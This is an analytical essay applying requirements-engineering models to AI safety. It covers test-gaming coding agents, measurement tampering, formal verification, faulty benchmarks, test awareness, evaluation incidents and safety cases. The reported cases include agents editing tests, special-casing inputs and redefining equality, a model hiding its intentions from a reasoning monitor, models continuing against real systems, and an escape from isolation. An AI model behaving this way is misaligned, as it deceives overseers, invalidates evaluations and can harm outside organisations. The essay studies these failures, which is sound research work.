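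The following table puts these cases into the reference model's terms, together with the coding agents discussed below.

| Case | Requirement (R) | What the developers reward (in place of S) | Domain assumption (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion box | the surroundings are as the designers want | a reward of 1 | observations reach the agent unaltered |
| Sandwich | there is food in the room | a picture, a weight and a button press | only food produces all three |
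| Vault | the diamond is in the vault | a video that shows the diamond | the camera shows what is in the room |
| Coding agent | the program does what the user asked | passing tests | only such a program passes |

In each case, W and the reward condition together imply R. But Jackson and Zave required a specification to constrain only what the machine controls, and the conditions in the third column break this rule. The developers expect the machine to satisfy these conditions by changing the world, and hope that it has no easier way to do so.

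### Tampering that researchers wrote by hand

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four datasets to study measurement tampering, which they define as manipulating several measurements to make a result look good when the desired outcome has not happened. In one dataset, each example is a short program in which a list called "vault" starts with an object called "Diamond". A protector and a robber each run some code. Three measurements then record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A robber can replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the shine and the description.

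The training data included 5,000 simple examples without tampering and 20,000 harder ones. In 10 per cent of the harder examples, all three measurements were positive although the diamond was gone. The detectors learned from the measurements alone, with no labels showing which were false. Roger and colleagues then calculated how often a detector gave a genuine positive a higher score than a false one.

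One technique starts from examples in which the measurements disagree. If the vault seems hard enough but not shiny enough, somebody may have tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. A detector trained on such failed attempts may also recognize successful ones. This and three other techniques beat simple methods on the diamond programs. On stories about AI systems with profit targets, the best technique was far from perfect. In the most realistic dataset, the task was to judge whether a function that passed its tests was correct. For example, a function that is supposed to add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. On this dataset, the simple methods worked better than most of the new ones.

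In 2023 Roger and colleagues had to write examples of tampering themselves or have a language model write stories about it. Since then, coding agents (systems based on language models that write, run and edit programs with little supervision) have produced examples on their own.

### Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written description. For instance, the description might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The instructions gave the description priority, so any agent that passed had cheated. The "one-off" version changed the expected answer in a single test, while the "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted another.

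OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs in real software projects. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions prohibited this. Others added a special case for the tested number, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. Some programs counted how often a test had called them, so that they could return different outputs for the same input.

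These rates apply when an agent has no honest way to pass, so they don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. They also vary greatly between models. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a preprint by a single researcher, tested newer Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 per cent, Opus 5.5 on 2.8 per cent and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7 per cent. Sonnet and Opus did not mention their special cases while working, but they described every one when Ghosh asked for a final report. ARC's idea of asking the system therefore worked here, although a person could have checked the models' answers by reading the code.

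Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used 30 tasks that agents could complete honestly, from a program that reads a common data format to a complete operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features, such as two separate database operations. Hidden tests combined these features in ways the description required. The measure is the difference between the pass rates:

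Δ = (pass rate on visible tests) − (pass rate on hidden tests)

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points on tasks whose solution had more than 25,000. In the most extreme example, an agent asked for a compiler delivered 2,900 lines of code that mostly looked up memorized answers to the tests.

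Zhao and colleagues apply the term "reward hacking" too broadly when they use it for this whole gap. The term usually means earning a reward without doing the intended task, but an agent that works honestly but badly can also build features that fail when combined. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill caused much of the gap. The memorized compiler is clearly reward hacking, but many of the other failures look more like that of Ariane's inertial units, which engineers had qualified separately but never tested with the real trajectory.

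Whether an agent has cheated also depends on what people want from it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists shortcuts in software repair tasks, including searching the internet for the bug's published fix. That fix may satisfy a company that wants a working program, but researchers can't use it to measure the agent's ability to repair software.

### Three figures for one model

In June 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using prohibited strategies as cheating, and it had to decide how to treat such cases. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out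 about hidden tests. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

| How METR treats attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

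The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of them robust.

The scoring program recorded a pass or a fail, but METR wanted to know what the model can do. Each row relies on a different assumption to get from scores to ability. Counting the attempts as failures is right only if the model could not have completed those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes is right only if it could have. Leaving them out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, but several long tasks that would have been most informative were not among them. It is impossible to tell from the scores which assumption is true. METR used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

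### When something searches for the gap

Ariane 5's engineers chose its trajectory for other reasons, and it happened to violate the software's assumption that the rocket's velocity would fit in a 16-bit number. For failures of this kind, an engineer can ask how often the world will produce the dangerous conditions. An optimizer's search can lead to those conditions, so it matters more whether they are easier to reach than the intended result.

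A simple model with invented figures shows the difference. Let h be the chance that a single attempt produces a program that does the task and passes the tests. Let c be the chance that it produces one that passes without doing the task. If an agent keeps trying until something passes, the share of false passes is:

c / (c + h)

| Task | h | c | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
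| Hard | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Impossible | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| Hard, with better tests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |

On the hard task, a single attempt gives a false pass once in 1,000 times. A developer who tried a few programs at random would probably conclude that the tests were reliable. But when an agent searches until it passes the same tests, 10 out of 11 passes are false.

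The model treats c as fixed, but training can increase it. If the reward depends on the tests, every successful trick makes similar tricks more likely in the next round. Adding a monitor to the reward can teach the system to avoid detection instead of abandoning the tricks. Ghosh cites earlier research in which a second model checked a coding model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. This worked well at first, but with too much training against the monitor, the coding model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

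Ariane 5 is a misleading comparison in this respect. Once engineers had found the false assumption about horizontal velocity, they could correct it, and the correction would not lead the rocket to exploit another. When a team blocks one shortcut for a learning system, further training may lead the system to another. The logical gap is the same in both cases, and obstacle analysis is still useful, but for a learning system the obstacles include anything it could do to produce the signal, however unlikely that would be by chance.

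### How far better signals close the gap

Many developers would reply that they can make c small enough and h large enough for practical purposes, and there is good evidence for this. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92 per cent to 1 per cent with stricter instructions, which told the agent to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, an option to flag a task for human attention cut the rate from 54 to 9 per cent. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, since an agent can't add a special case for a test it hasn't seen.

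When Ghosh added one sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for tests, the model cheated on 1 of 60 tasks instead of 22 and did no worse on ordinary tasks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model that read the agents' work was highly effective at recognizing clear cases of cheating, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only a little.

Developers can also look for faulty signals before an agent starts work. *SpecGuard* (2026) translates a task's description and its tests into formal logic, then uses the proof checker Lean to certify when no program could satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator, it missed 8.1 per cent of conflicts, while a language model acting as a judge missed 39.8 per cent. The certificate covers only the formal version of the task, so someone still has to check that the translation matches the description's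 meaning.

Broader training seems to help too. Zhong and colleagues found that newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7, though OpenAI's models improved less. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. More capable systems therefore don't always cheat more, since greater skill also makes the honest solution easier to find.

Most of these improvements shrink as the tasks become longer or more realistic. Strict instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems, but on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks they only reduced it from 66 to 54 per cent. The option to flag a task reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for OpenAI's models. Automated monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the realistic ones. Hiding the tests also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. In SpecBench, even the strongest models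 had a gap, and giving agents more time to revise their programs did not reliably remove it.

The claim that better signals close most of the gap is therefore well supported for short programming tasks with clear instructions. It has little support for longer tasks, and METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are evidence against it. In the successful cases, researchers could also measure each improvement because they had already identified the false passes, using a way to establish R that did not depend on the agent's visible tests. The vault has no equivalent of the hidden tests, so a developer can't tell whether a new signal has prevented the theft or only made it harder to notice.

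METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, partly because OpenAI did not train the model to make its written reasoning look better. But METR says it might become more concerned if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model could have learned to evade detection.

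## What proofs and tests of an AI system can establish

To help decide whether a trained system is safe to use, developers can prove something about it mathematically, run it on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with automatic marking), or observe it in situations they have set up. Drawing conclusions about the world from any of these checks requires a domain assumption.

| Check | Direct result | Assumption that connects it to the world |
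|---|---|---|
| Proof | the system meets a formal condition, given a formal model of its surroundings | the model is accurate wherever the proof relies on it |
| Benchmark | the system's answers passed certain tests | answers pass if and only if they do what people want |
| Behavioural test | the system behaved acceptably in certain situations | it will behave the same way in use |

### Proofs that include a world model

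*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that the most dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. It asks for three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

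In the reference model's terms, the world model is W. The safety specification is usually R, despite its name, because it describes effects in the world. The verifier supplies the satisfaction argument. The scheme has no separate S, since nobody writes one for a trained network, so the verifier has to show directly that the network, or each output it proposes, is acceptable given W. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the traditional form of this task:

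E, M ⊨ P

Here E is the environment, M the system and P the property that engineers want to prove. Engineers write E down to make their assumptions explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model for the same reason that McCarthy needed a theory of pilots and radios. Without such a model, engineers can verify only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, but they often care about outcomes in the world.

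Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At the lowest level, developers have no explicit model, and their assumptions are implicit in the training data. The next level is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher levels include causal models that human experts have audited and models that engineers have formally verified against the laws of physics. The highest level needs no model, because the safety specification holds in every possible world. A proof that a program sorts a list correctly can come close to this level, but no proof about the heart monitor can, because in some possible worlds the nurse is deaf.

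People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of actions each person might take and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. For the heart monitor, W could allow the nurse to be anywhere on the ward, so the proof would succeed only if the buzzer were audible throughout the ward. If W also allows the nurse to leave the ward, the proof fails until the designers add something like a pager. A broader W is more likely to be true, but fewer systems can satisfy R under it.

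The model can also include an allowance for its own errors. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps should meet it in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 1,000, this is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but 37 per cent over 1,000. The value of ε is itself a domain assumption, and engineers can't safely estimate it from ordinary operation. A system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find the rare situations in which the model is wrong, just as coding agents find the gaps in their tests.

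### The argument over guarantees

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, puts environment modelling first among its five challenges. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit for designing and analysing such systems, uses city traffic as its example. Designers may not know which people and vehicles will be around a driverless car, let alone what they intend to do. The toolkit does at least make R easier to state, because here a requirement on the world is, unusually, easier to formalize than one at the interface. Engineers specify the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it must not hit anyone, because it is extremely hard to define formally what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image.

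Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are unrealistic in the near term. As an example of the best existing practice, he describes how engineers at JPL used PropCheck to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or hardware faults such as a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions to software, and about half of those missions have failed. On these figures, eliminating every software failure would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent. Proofs might not achieve even that, since Polar Lander's program satisfied the literal wording of its software requirements.

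His main example is a machine that synthesizes DNA. He argues that to prove it can't produce anything harmful, engineers would have to simulate a new virus in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the simulation would also need detailed data about their initial state. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that scientists can't yet identify about 40 per cent of human RNA.

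A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that Dickson was attacking a claim nobody needed to make. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which a machine could achieve by checking each order against a list. But they also propose a system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against this second proposal but weak against the first, which needs no simulated bodies. Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine checks orders against the list correctly, because that proof doesn't have to cover the biology. To conclude that nobody will make a dangerous virus with the machine, they would also need the domain assumption that the list contains every dangerous sequence.

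Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer. This is a problem of designation, because somebody has to establish which real machine the proof is about. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest tamper-proof hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone interferes with it. That would help with later tampering but not with a mistake in the design.

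Martinez Suñe, defending the approach, objects to Dickson's claim that its supporters expect failure rates of zero, because a safety specification can allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures helped reduce the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. Dickson accepts that such models are useful but says that engineers get estimates from them, not guarantees. Part of this dispute is about the word "guarantee", and the bridge failure rate is a good result whichever word is used. A bound calculated from W is guaranteed to hold in the model but is an estimate of what will happen in the world.

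Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it could, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI system needs only one harmful plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a proof of safety has to cover every way the system could cause harm. Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can check them in a way they can't when the assumptions are hidden in a training set.

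In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the position paper, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but argued that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify existing ones. He added that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter doubted that this helps, because someone who knew only those laws and had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells.

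The strongest objection in that discussion concerns software alone. A programmer can prove that a program behaves as intended, even under attack. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of ordinary requests, because the proof would need a model of every server the program might contact. This is a problem of W even though every part of the environment is digital and follows exact rules.

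Omohundro's aim turned out to be narrower than the essay had suggested. He wants to protect infrastructure, for example by proving that hardware does not leak secret keys to a specified class of attackers. How to model the people involved remains an open question. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology broad enough to show that an AI system will not exploit it. Listing everything a person might do would help little, because the list would have to include being persuaded to switch off the safeguards.

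Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system in operation for signs that the world model is wrong, with a backup that can take over. A critic of the reply to critiques called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee", but it doesn't undermine the plan, because the proof of R assumes W and the monitor looks for evidence against W.

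Existing proofs about learned systems mostly concern much smaller worlds. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a neural network that had learned to add. The speaker's group automatically extracted a program from the network, then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. The speaker calls this a toy example, and its W contains only arithmetic. SpecGuard, the 2026 system that certifies contradictions between a coding task and its tests, is more practical, but its formal world contains only the translated task and tests. Proofs look most promising where engineers can build the environment as well as the machine, as with a lock, a chip or a sealed computer, and least promising where the outcome depends on living bodies or people's decisions.

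### Benchmarks that reject correct answers

The tests in SWE-bench, a collection of software bugs used to test coding agents, have to represent what somebody wanted the software to do. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, explains how the benchmark works. Each task is a problem that a user reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that programmers have since fixed. The AI model receives the report and the old code, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should keep passing, to check that the change has not broken anything else.

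Researchers who treat the score as a measure of ability assume that a change passes the tests if and only if it fixes the reported problem. As with the wheel pulses on an aircraft, this contains two assumptions. The first is that any change that passes the tests fixes the problem, which is false if an agent passes by cheating or if the tests miss a fault. The second is that any change that fixes the problem passes the tests, which is false if the tests check for something that isn't in the report.

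OpenAI had tried to remove bad tasks in 2024. Experienced software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It later audited the 138 of these that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each task. OpenAI reports that 59.4 per cent of the 138 had material faults in their tests, their descriptions or both, which made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working programs. In an invented example, a task description might ask for dates to sort correctly, while the test calls a function named `sort_dates` that the description never mentions.

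The figure of 59.4 per cent covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model had struggled with and where faulty tests were most likely to turn up. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. These faulty tasks matter little when models solve a third of the benchmark, but they make up much of what remains once models solve most of it. If no one could pass those 82 tasks by working from the description, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84 per cent. A higher score would then suggest that the model had guessed the missing details or had seen the published fix in its training data.

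OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company then audited SWE-bench Pro and found serious faults in about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks, again including tests that were too strict.

Careful people keep making this mistake because a bug report often allows several reasonable solutions, while its tests may accept only one. A test can represent what users want only if its author has separated what they need from one programmer's way of providing it. Three reviewers per task were not enough to do this reliably. The faults became easier to find after a strong model repeatedly failed the same tasks, which gave reviewers a reason to ask whether the model or the test was wrong.

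### Behaviour under test and behaviour in use

Even when a test measures the right thing, developers usually want to know how the system will behave later. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That estimate applies only if driving conditions stay the same. The cars themselves could change those conditions if other drivers get used to them and start driving more aggressively around them.

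Longer tasks can also invalidate test results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods. During limited internal use, staff observed failures that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. The company suspended access, built new tests from what it had learned, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

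A system may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. The heart monitor can't do this, though the nurses can, by answering the buzzer faster while an inspector is on the ward. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system could detect features that occur only in the test environment and use them to defeat the evaluation. Let a be the share of tests that the system recognizes, t its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and m its rate when it believes the situation is real. The rate that testers observe is:

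at + (1 − a)m

Suppose the system misbehaves in 5 per cent of the situations it believes are real and never in a test it recognizes. If it recognizes 2 per cent of tests, the testers observe misbehaviour in 4.9 per cent of them, close to the true rate. If it recognizes 95 per cent, they observe misbehaviour in only 0.25 per cent. They would get the same result if the system recognized no tests and misbehaved one-twentieth as often. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

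Behavioural tests are still useful, because a bad result is much easier to interpret than a good one. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose release OpenAI cancelled. In internal tests, the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. To conclude that the model was unfit for release, OpenAI only had to assume that users would sometimes put it in similar situations. If the model had passed, OpenAI would have needed a stronger assumption to conclude that it was fit for release, namely that the tests had covered every kind of situation that mattered.

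### When the test environment was real

Evaluators also make assumptions about the test environment. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the models' task was to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional scenario. The following table compares what Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, believed about the environment with what was true.

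| Belief | Fact |
|---|---|
| The test machines had no internet access | They had live access |
| Every system the models could reach was part of the exercise | Some belonged to real organizations |
| The target company in one scenario was fictional | Its name matched the domain name of a real company's website |

Anthropic attributes the first mistake to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. It had run the models without the safeguards in its released products, to measure everything the models could do, and it writes that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The safety of the exercise therefore depended on the domain assumption that the evaluation was contained, and careful checks of the network beforehand could have exposed the mistake. The earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic found all three in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs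 after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. The incidents involved six runs, about 1 in 23,500, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic had been able to reach had not noticed anything.

The models shared the false belief because Anthropic's instructions told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. A realistic target was no evidence against this, since such tests often include realistic details. The models responded differently to better evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real, but carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself otherwise, partly because the systems' date was in 2026. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

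Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That reasonably describes how the models came to be on the internet, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after identifying the system as real. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the newest model's better behaviour, because these were three separate incidents and not a controlled comparison.

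In these incidents, the models did harm because they mistook reality for a test. The usual worry about test awareness is that a model will behave well because it recognizes a test. When a model believes that nothing is real, a test can measure what it is able to do but gives little evidence of what it would do if it thought people could get hurt. If designers make the simulation convincing enough to find out, a model that has met many convincing simulations may be slower to believe in a real emergency.

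The disclosure that prompted Anthropic's review concerned a different failure. OpenAI's models had been in an isolated environment, but they broke out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A check before the test could have refuted Anthropic's assumption of isolation, which was false from the start, but OpenAI's assumption became false only when the models broke out during the test. A check beforehand would have needed to establish that no model could find a way out, which is a claim about the abilities the evaluators were trying to measure.

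### Safety cases

No single proof or test covers all these assumptions, so some developers now combine their evidence in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". The domain assumptions belong in the description of that context. Safety cases resemble the dependability cases that Daniel Jackson recommended for ordinary software. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why they think those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

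*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories. One is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. Whether this is true depends on what the system can use as well as on the system itself. A model that can't do serious harm through a chat window might be able to once somebody connects it to a laboratory or lets it run for a week. The argument then needs to be redone, for the same reason that Ariane 4's guidance software should have been analyzed again before it flew on Ariane 5.

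In September 2026 OpenAI published a plan for making a safety case before it trains a new model. Mowshowitz was not sure the plan would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would put the company "miles ahead" of existing practice. By November, safety cases were part of OpenAI's process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on isolation and trains its most advanced models with no live internet access. Since the Hugging Face incident, it no longer relies on isolation alone.

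The table sets out three of its safeguards. The last column contains inferences about what each one needs to be true.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI does | Domain assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet | those models search at least as hard and as well as the one in training |
| Monitoring | looks for unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions | a model that means to do harm will reveal it there |
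| Alignment | evaluates behaviour in training and before release | the model will behave the same way in use |

OpenAI uses several layers so that it depends less on any one of them. This helps much less if the layers fail together, as Ariane's two inertial units did. If each of the three layers misses 1 dangerous action in 10, and the misses are independent, only 1 in 1,000 gets past them all. But a model that is good at concealing its intentions could mislead the monitor and also pass the alignment tests. If those two layers always fail together, 1 dangerous action in 100 gets through.

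According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested in late 2026 that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. They left open how to enforce this. OpenAI favours setting the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better prediction.

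Perplexity is easy to calculate from a model's outputs, but regulators would want to know what the model could do in the world. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that values from different laboratories are hard to compare. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity even if one is much more dangerous. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

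For the first level, OpenAI proposes that the criteria focus on whether people can monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. Progress therefore tends to undermine the assumption behind the monitoring layer. In a record like the hospital's, the "valid while" entry for this assumption would have to name a level of capability, and the developers would need to test the assumption again before each new model reached that level.

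## Whether designer intent is always a requirement on the world

The proofs, tests and safety cases for AI systems all needed a domain assumption before they supported any conclusion about the world. Some requirements engineers treat this as part of what alignment means. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) use the formula "W and S imply R" to describe the alignment of learning systems, where S covers whatever behaviour the system has learned. On this view, nobody can call a system aligned without saying what they assume about its surroundings. A stronger claim is that designer intent is inherently a requirement on the world, and that no check at the interface could establish by itself that a system meets it.

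### The argument and an example

The claim rests on three premises:

1. Designers of AI systems want outcomes that depend on hidden phenomena.
2. For at least one of these outcomes, there are two possible worlds in which the machine sends and receives exactly the same signals, but the outcome occurs in only one of them.
3. An interface-level check gives the same verdict whenever the signals are the same.

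So no check at the interface can establish by itself that the designers got what they wanted. The third premise is true by definition, and the conclusion follows by the earlier proof about worlds that look the same, so critics have to dispute one of the first two premises.

The claim would be false without the word "alone", because engineers often draw sound conclusions by combining tests at the interface with assumptions they have accepted about the world. "Inherently" strengthens the claim. It means that the gap comes from what people want machines for, so better sensors might narrow it but would never close it. It could also mean that everything a designer wants concerns the world, in which case a single counterexample would refute the claim.

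Suppose a clinic gives an AI assistant to patients with high blood pressure. Each morning a patient puts on a cuff that sends a reading to the assistant. The assistant asks whether she has taken her tablets, answers her questions, and refers her to a doctor if the reading is dangerously high. The clinic wants her health to improve and, above all, her risk of a stroke to fall.

In one world, a patient takes her blood pressure tablets and her readings fall from 160 to 130. In another, the tablets make her dizzy and she stops taking them. To avoid a lecture, she puts the cuff on her husband's arm and writes that all is well. His readings happen to match hers from the first world. The assistant receives the same numbers and messages in both worlds and gives the same replies, so the log is identical whether or not she is recovering.

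Even if the readings are hers, the word "improve" is also a problem because it implies a comparison with what would have happened without the assistant, which a log doesn't record.

The clinic can learn more by looking beyond the interface. A nurse can visit the patient and measure her blood pressure. The clinic can also give the assistant to 1,000 patients chosen at random, withhold it from another 1,000, and count the strokes in each group over several years. The comparison would be good evidence about the outcome the clinic wants, though applying it to later patients assumes that they resemble those in the trial.

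### Intentions about outputs and conduct

Some of what designers want concerns only the interface, so their intent is not always a requirement on the world. A developer may want replies of fewer than 200 words, or in a format that another program can read. Software can check every reply and block those that fail, and no fact about a patient could make the result of that check wrong. Mathematical tasks such as factorising a number are similar, which is why Jackson excluded them from his account.

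It is harder to say how much of what designers want is of this kind. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on steering AI systems with written instructions, finds that researchers use "alignment" both for broad goals, such as users' safety, and for specific behaviours that they can test. One way to sort these is to ask why the designer wants the behaviour. The format the clinic wants is an interface matter, but its purpose goes beyond the interface, because the clinic wants its records program to read the replies and put each reading in the right patient's file.

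Daniel Berry, one of the teachers of the Waterloo course on the reference model, gives an example in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* in which the same performance serves one purpose but not another. A program looks for pictures of stop signs among 1,000 images, 200 of which contain one. It returns 400 images, 190 of which contain one, so it finds 95 per cent of the stop-sign pictures, but only 47.5 per cent of the images it returns are correct.

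This is good enough for people collecting pictures to train another system, since they can check 400 images and discard the wrong ones faster than they could search 1,000. In a driverless car, nobody has time to check. The car would keep stopping for signs that weren't there, and the drivers behind might run into it. The scores are the same in both cases, so whether they are good enough depends on how the program's answers are used.

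Berry thinks nobody can write a usable specification that identifies all and only the images with stop signs. A brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives choosing the pictures that contain a traffic light as an example of a task that is relatively easy for designers to describe precisely. The two positions are compatible because a designer can say what they want in one sentence, but no one can turn that sentence into a rule about pixels.

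A more ambitious objection is that designers could replace goals about outcomes with rules of conduct. Instead of asking the assistant to improve anyone's health, the clinic could require it never to recommend more than the prescribed dose and to refer every reading above 180 to a doctor. These rules meet Jackson and Zave's conditions for a specification, because they constrain only the assistant's messages and depend only on what it has already received. People often judge professionals this way. For example, a doctor who follows accepted practice usually isn't at fault if the patient dies.

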